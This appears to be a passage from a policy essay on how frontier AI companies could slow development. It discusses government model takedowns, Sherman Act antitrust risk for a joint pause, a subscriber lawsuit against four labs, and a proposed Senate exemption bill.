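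Supporters of free markets raised a related concern in June, after the Commerce Department forced two of Anthropic's models off the market. R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who wrote that "arbitrary, unexplained" use of export controls would make companies "slow-walk new models". They said this would harm the whole industry, including people who disagreed with Anthropic's views on regulation.

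The best reply is that the June withdrawal happened without a new statute. Federal officials already have a crude power to remove models, so a law with proper limits could protect companies better. Amodei's June proposal included limits, and in November he added that officials should follow a set administrative process, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

A law could strengthen these principles by requiring officials to publish their standard, explain each decision in writing and defend it before a judge within weeks. Outsiders could then see whether officials had treated two companies differently after similar test results.

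### Would an agreed slowdown be illegal?

The companies could try to avoid most of these problems by agreeing among themselves to slow down. But Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, usually including agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, whatever the companies' reasons. A joint pause looks a lot like an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or sell new products (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

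Safety may not be a valid defense even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that engineers who competed on price would do dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders. But few company lawyers would want to test this, since a successful claimant can recover three times its losses.

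The legal risk of a pause depends on how companies arrange it. Felstead considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a safety test, other developers stop work on similar models, and all resume once they have dealt with the danger. The risk is low if each company decides for itself, much higher if they sign an agreement with each other, and somewhere in between if each signs a separate contract with the same auditor. But the commitments, inspections and penalties that would make a pause credible are also good evidence of an agreement.

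Amodei's September essay asked the government for a narrow waiver to let companies discuss safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies violated antitrust law by agreeing to slow down, and that this made the subscriptions less valuable (Associated Press, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

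*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a complaint by subscribers who had no leaked documents and relied almost entirely on the executives' public remarks. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as the offer, his rivals' replies as acceptance, and his request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew the legal risk. The case is weak if the companies only praised an idea, because the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that similar behaviour by competitors does not by itself establish an agreement. However, OpenAI's policy chief said that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, and the subscribers will want to know what the three companies discussed.

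Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks had already drafted an exemption, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It would let companies share information about serious AI security risks and agree to delay training or release. Before any joint delay, they would have to describe the risk and the scope of the restriction to the Justice Department in writing. If sued, they would have to prove they had acted in good faith and almost entirely for security. The attorney general could ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to increase the overall danger. That might include a delay that helped China, since the bill's list of risks covers AI that China develops in a threatening way.

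The bill has two weaknesses. First, companies would need to give notice but not get approval, and the public would never see the notice. Second, almost any delay has some commercial effect, so companies might struggle to prove that they had no other substantial purpose.

Senators at one point secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026) in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. But by October the Trump administration was hostile to the companies' request (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and Congress had not enacted an exemption by early December. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

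Many competition lawyers would prefer official guidance to a special exemption from antitrust law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of experts about this in November, and almost none wanted Congress to write an exemption. One warned of a "long history" of industries using safety to justify standards that restricted competition. Several suggested that a company ask the Justice Department or the FTC for an opinion on a particular plan, but according to Just Security, such opinions often take months. The two agencies have been consulting on new general guidance since February, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market group, urged them to include safe harbours for work on AI safety.

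Anthropic's November delay avoids the antitrust problem because Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements, and Anthropic acted alone. A rival could lawfully copy the delay if it decided to independently. A statute that required every developer to stop at a certain point would also avoid the problem, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Developers may lobby for such a law together, because the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that the Act does not forbid joint appeals to government. The subscribers suing the four companies say they do not object to such lobbying either.
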